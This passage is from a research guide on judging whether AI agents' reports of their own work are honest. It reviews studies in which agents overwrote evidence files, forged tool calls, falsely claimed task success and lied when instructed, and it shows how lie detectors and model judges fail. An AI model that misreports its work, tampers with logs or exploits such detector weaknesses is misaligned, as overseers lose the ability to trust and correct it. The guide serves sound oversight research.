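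The final state of a system can also mislead an investigator even without a bad report. In the experiments in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents could trigger hidden code while they worked, and the code left a marker file when it ran. Some agents deleted or overwrote the marker. In a run where the hidden code never ran, the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. To find out what had happened, the researchers had to combine the agents' commands with a separate history of file changes.

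Agents set off the hidden code in 62 runs, but only 13 of their final reports mentioned the security problem. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although the independent logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. In these three reports, the agents volunteered an embarrassing problem, which a forensic rater might see as a sign of candour, but their most important claim was false. It's unclear whether the agents knew that the code had run.

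Agents may also tamper with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of forged tool calls. The safest record is therefore one that the surrounding program writes as each call happens and stores where the agent can't change it. A reader should also check that a "tool result" comes from that record, since GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote its own.

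### Whether wording alone gives an invented report away

Readers often have the report but not the log, and would like to know whether the report's wording shows that the agent did the work. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would compare an agent's reports based on real results in its context window with reports it invented for the same tasks.

The closest test is Advani's, which uses simulated customer-service conversations in which a database shows whether the agent completed the task. In about half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in its last message. A simple classifier that saw only the last message separated these false claims from real successes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was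 only 0.66 to 0.70. On the bell-curve model, g falls from about 1.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7. The classifier had evidently relied heavily on vocabulary specific to one kind of business.

The result also depends on how Advani labelled the messages. Advani counted a failed task as a false success if the last message contained phrases such as "successfully" and did not admit failure. The real successes did not have to contain those phrases, so the classifier could have been partly detecting the selection rule. When training and test tasks overlapped, hiding the 30 words most closely tied to the rule hardly changed the AUROC, so the rule is less likely to be the whole explanation.

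A more basic problem is that a false claim of success may still describe real work. An agent that cancelled the wrong flight could accurately report the cancellation from a real tool result, and Advani would count the message as a false success. The classifier may therefore be detecting the kinds of task agents fail at rather than invented reports.

Readers judge an agent's report less accurately when they trust its confident tone. Advani asked five language models, using several sets of instructions, to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. None reached an AUROC above 0.65, and the judges tended to accept an agent's confident final message as evidence that it had finished. People can make a similar mistake. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 answers without seeing the correct tool results. They disagreed with the automatic check on 18 answers, and in eight of those the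 agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

The order of events in an agent's report might indicate whether the report is accurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plans that agents announced with the actions they took and the reports they wrote. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more closely the order of events in its report resembled the plan instead of the log (a correlation of .55 over 2,327 sessions). This resembles a liar's use of a script, and CBCA treats an account that is too orderly as suspicious. But an agent that followed its plan would also write a report that matches it, so the two cases can only be told apart by checking the log.

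The most promising evidence is in a report's content rather than its style. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and recorded which lines an agent had to read to find each one. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the necessary lines and 1.8% when they had not. A report that correctly identifies a planted defect is strong evidence that the agent read the relevant lines. However, the reader has to know that the defect is real, and an agent that found one defect may still have left half the files unopened.

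## Step six: validate a cue before relying on it

Researchers have tested very few cues on honest and dishonest texts by the same model. Someone who wants to rely on a cue will usually have to run that test first, in roughly this order:

1. Name the cause that should make the cue more common in honest texts.
2. State what would have to be true of this model and this task for the cause to operate.
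3. Have the same model write honest and dishonest texts about the same events.
4. Score the texts without knowing which are which.
5. Repeat the test on new topics and with other models.
6. Compare the cue with simply checking the facts.

Suppose a hotel's pool closed on Saturday because a pump failed, and the manager wants the booking assistant to tell guests that it closed for cleaning. Someone reading the assistant's explanations hopes that specific details, such as times, machine parts and staff names, indicate honesty. They might, because an honest assistant can copy these details from the maintenance log, while a dishonest one has to omit them to avoid revealing the pump failure.

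This cause operates only if the log is in the context window and conflicts with the lie. If the assistant lied about something the log doesn't cover, such as the hotel's refund policy, it could still copy the details.

### Four kinds of text from one model

The test combines two instructions with two amounts of information. In half the runs, the assistant has to tell guests the real reason the pool closed, and in the other half it has to say the pool closed for cleaning. Within each half, some runs have the full maintenance log in the context window, and the others have only a one-line note that a pump failed.

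Every run includes that line because an assistant with no information about the closure could only confabulate a reason, not lie about it.

The table shows invented averages for specific details per 100 words. The hotel review studies included honest reviews by guests but no honest ones by a model, so they could not have filled both honest columns.

| What the cue tracks | Honest, with log | Honest, without log | Dishonest, with log | Dishonest, without log |
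|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to the record | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Honesty, but only with the record | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Write H for the honest averages and D for the dishonest ones, with a subscript 1 if the log was available and 0 if it was not. Then

effect of honesty = [(H₁ − D₁) + (H₀ − D₀)] ÷ 2

effect of the record = [(H₁ − H₀) + (D₁ − D₀)] ÷ 2

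The effects are 3 and 0 in the first row, 0 and 3 in the second, and both 0 in the third. In the last row both are 1.5, which hides the real pattern. Looking at the differences separately shows that H₁ − D₁ is 3 and H₀ − D₀ is 0, as one would expect if honest assistants copy from the log and dishonest ones avoid it. A reader could use such a cue only after confirming that the assistant had the log, since an honest assistant without it scores as low as a dishonest one.

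Real averages will also differ by chance. About 16/g² independent texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of g standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 67 texts per group for a g of 0.49, the effect size for verifiable details in human studies, and about 237 for a g of 0.26.

The closest human precedent is *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022). Some participants reviewed smartphones they owned, either honestly or by giving the opposite of their real opinion. Others wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers added Amazon reviews, matched by phone and star rating as far as possible, and trained a classifier on different pairs of groups. The ranges below cover positive and negative reviews.

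| Honest reviews | Fake reviews | What differs besides honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who owned the phone | Participants who owned the phone | Nothing | 60–70% |
| Participants who owned the phone | Participants who did not | Ownership | 66–74% |
| Amazon customers | Participants who owned the phone | Where the reviews came from | 84–87% |
| Amazon customers | Participants who did not | Both | 88% |

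The classifier distinguished Amazon's reviews from participants' honest ones about as well as it performed in the third row, even though neither set was supposed to contain lies. Most of its apparent success at detecting lies therefore came from differences between the sources of the reviews, although some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake.

Soldner and colleagues had no honest reviews by people who did not own the phone, because a non-owner cannot honestly write as an owner. The pool test can include the equivalent condition, since an assistant without the log can still honestly report the one line it has.

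### Length, topic and style

A longer text has room for more details, so the simplest control is to ask for the same number of words in all four cells and count details per 100 words. If length itself is the cue, the test designer should leave it unrestricted and analyse it separately.

Every event should appear in all four cells to control for topic. A set of 100 events could include the pool closure, broken lifts and lost bookings. Anyone who trains a classifier should keep all the texts about one event in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier can learn the vocabulary of a particular incident.

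Style is harder to control because the instructions affect it. The honest and dishonest prompts should match except for what the assistant has to tell guests. Both should mention cleaning, so that the word alone does not identify the dishonest text. Neither should describe how liars write, since Gemma produced a stereotype of deceptive style when prompted to.

A third instruction can show whether the cue responds to dishonesty or to any unusual request. Morales and colleagues tested this for reasoning length by adding an indifferent role to their truthful and lying ones. In the pool test, the assistant could be told to give the real reason in the style of a holiday brochure. If that changed the number of details as much as lying did, the cue would be of little use.

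Using another model to paraphrase all the texts and even out their style could remove the difference under study or add a new one, since Llama's plain paraphrases made about a third of human lies pass as truthful.

### Making sure the model lied

A model told to lie may not do so, and a false answer may be an error. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a reply that asserts at least one statement the model believes to be false, given the preceding context. Sometimes the transcript alone is enough to tell whether a reply meets this definition. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask the model under neutral conditions or rely on a belief it acquired in training.

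The line about the pump puts the relevant fact in the transcript, but the assistant could still overlook or misread it. A neutral check helps detect this. Von Klinski and colleagues asked the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, and discarded questions it did not answer correctly. In the pool test, this would mean keeping the same context window, removing the instruction about what to tell guests, and asking five times why the pool closed. If any answer is "for cleaning", the event should be dropped from the test.

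Huan and colleagues compare rates of wrong answers with and without a reason to lie. If the assistant gives a wrong reason in 4% of neutral runs and 60% of runs with the manager's order, the order accounts for about 56 of those 60 percentage points. We still can't tell from this comparison which individual wrong answers were errors rather than lies.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* how unreliable such labels can be. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with all the facts available, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the doubtful ones involved flattery. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes shifted the answer randomly towards or away from that opinion, and the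 original method counted the shifts towards it as lies. Asking each question neutrally several times would show how often the answer changes without pressure.

Even a stable contradiction can have an explanation other than deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three. The first is that the behavior is a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice could be reacting to the name without intending to mislead anyone.

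A model may also be role-playing. One prompt from an honesty benchmark gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would probably write prompts like those in the benchmark, the model often named AI safety researchers.

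The third is a change of belief. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

A model may also reveal that its answer is false. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of a test from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and it allowed only a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. The answer was false, but the model was hardly trying to make the user believe it. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the test.

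Actions can be better evidence of belief than words. Suppose the assistant also has access to the hotel's other software. If it orders a replacement pump but tells a guest that the pool is closed for cleaning, the order shows that it was using the information it concealed. Smith and colleagues regard an action that contradicts an assertion as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, and think agents may therefore be easier to study than chatbots.

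Training a model to lie does not remove the problem. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One, trained to hold a secret belief that its user was female, assumed a male user in 23% of new situations. Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers can prove a model holds a belief it denies only if they can already detect the lie in some setting. Every labelled collection will therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect, and a cue that works on the collection may fail on those.

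### Blind scoring, and models as judges

The raters should see only the texts, in random order, and a written definition of what counts as a specific detail. They should not know which cell a text came from or which result the researcher expects. A rater will guess both from a text that mentions the manager's order, so the researcher should set such texts aside and report how many there were. A second rater should score a sample to show whether the definition is clear enough.

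Language models can make the same mistakes as an untrained reader when asked which texts are honest. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) had three models judge human statements and explain their verdicts. All three treated specific detail as a sign of truth. The researchers examined 86 hotel reviews that Llama 3.1 had judged for this reason. It had called 67 deceptive because they lacked detail, 13 of them wrongly, and 19 truthful because they were detailed, seven of them wrongly.

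In the four-cell test, a judge with this habit would tend to rate explanations written with access to the log as honest, including those that claim the pool closed for cleaning. The researcher could then mistake a measure of access to the log for a measure of honesty.

The verdicts also depend heavily on the model and the wording of the question. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. When asked neutrally, GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the reviews truthful, and o3 called 57.5% truthful. Claude 3.5 Haiku called 79.5% truthful when asked neutrally, 65.5% when told that a review might be deceptive, and 55.5% when told that half of them were. The highest accuracy was 74.5%, achieved by o3.

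Velutharambath and colleagues told their models to put the author's intention above factual accuracy, but the models' explanations still relied on whether the claims were correct. With a simple prompt, the models tended to call texts truthful. Asking the smaller models to reason first made them more likely to answer "deceptive" but did not reliably make them more accurate.

Repeating a judgment many times does not remove a bias. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people's honesty. The experiments used over 19,000 "AI participants" (Michigan State University, 2025), all of them the same model with different personas. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about feelings towards friends.

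Most of these judges are old, and all were tested on human statements. Larger models can do much better at detecting other models' lies. Hopkins and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B with simple prompts. But they gave the judges whole conversations, which can contain the pressure to lie or facts that contradict the answer, so the result does not show that a lie can be detected from its wording alone.

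Using a model to count the cue under the written definition is safer than using it to give verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest this kind of counting as a use for software in general. People can then check the model's counts on a sample of texts. Anyone who does want a model's verdicts should put them through the same four-cell test as any other cue.

### New topics and other models

Success on one kind of lie is weak evidence of success on another. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to recognise lies by models of the same family. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds. Transfer seemed to depend on surface resemblance. Training on one type of false claim of inability helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretended inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

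Results on Liars' Bench are a similar reason for caution. The benchmark includes both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they learned to tell in training, and Cooney and colleagues report that two established kinds of detector performed near chance in many of its settings.

A researcher testing the detail count should therefore try it on incidents of a new kind, such as billing disputes, and on at least one model from another developer. The researcher should also check separately whether the new model is lying, because Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt that makes one model lie may make another role-play or confess.

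The cut-off for calling a text dishonest also needs to be tested on new texts. When Cooney and colleagues repeated earlier work on a detector that reads internal states, they found a discrepancy in the code that set its cut-off. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. Loconte and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, freezing the trained classifier, and then testing it on newly collected texts. For the detail count, this means writing down the definition and the cut-off before generating the final texts.

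Shared contests also separate the people who build a detector from the people who write the test. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes one from July 2026, in which 19 teams competed over a month to build the best AI lie detector. Teams could follow their scores on a leaderboard, so a fair final comparison would need texts that had never been used to calculate those scores.

### Flags among 1,000 reports

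Even a cue that passes all these tests can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports from its agents, 50 of them false, and its detector correctly classifies 74.4% of the false reports and 74.4% of the honest ones. That is the average accuracy Loconte and colleagues found for software on human statements.

False reports flagged: 50 × 0.744 ≈ 37

Honest reports flagged: 950 × 0.256 ≈ 243

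Share of flags that are right: 37 ÷ (37 + 243) ≈ 13%

Of the 280 reports the detector flags, 243 are honest, so a flag is not proof of a lie. The detector also misses 13 of the 50 false reports. Its accuracy is 74.4%, lower than the 95% from calling every report honest. The detectors in Loconte and colleagues' review had the same weakness. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% from always choosing that class.

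The share of correct flags depends strongly on how many reports are false.

| False reports per 1,000 | False reports flagged | Honest reports flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 253 | 3% |
| 50 | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| 200 | 149 | 205 | 42% |
| 500 | 372 | 128 | 74% |

Most validation studies use equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts, as in the last row. Before relying on a detector, the company should check a random sample of its own reports to find out which row is closest to its situation.

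The flags are still somewhat useful for deciding which reports to check first. If the company checked 280 reports at random, it would expect to find 14 false ones, compared with 37 among the 280 flagged reports. An unflagged report is slightly more trustworthy than the average report, since 1.8% of unflagged reports are false, compared with 5% of all reports.

Where a record exists, a cue should perform at least as well as checking the facts against it. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unfaithful, Yang and colleagues' log-checking detector would flag about 44 of them and about 21 faithful ones, so about two thirds of its flags would be right.

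The hotel manager may not need a detector. If it takes a minute to compare an explanation with the maintenance log, checking all 1,000 takes about 17 hours. Checking only the 280 that a 74.4% accurate cue would flag takes less than five hours but misses 13 false explanations.
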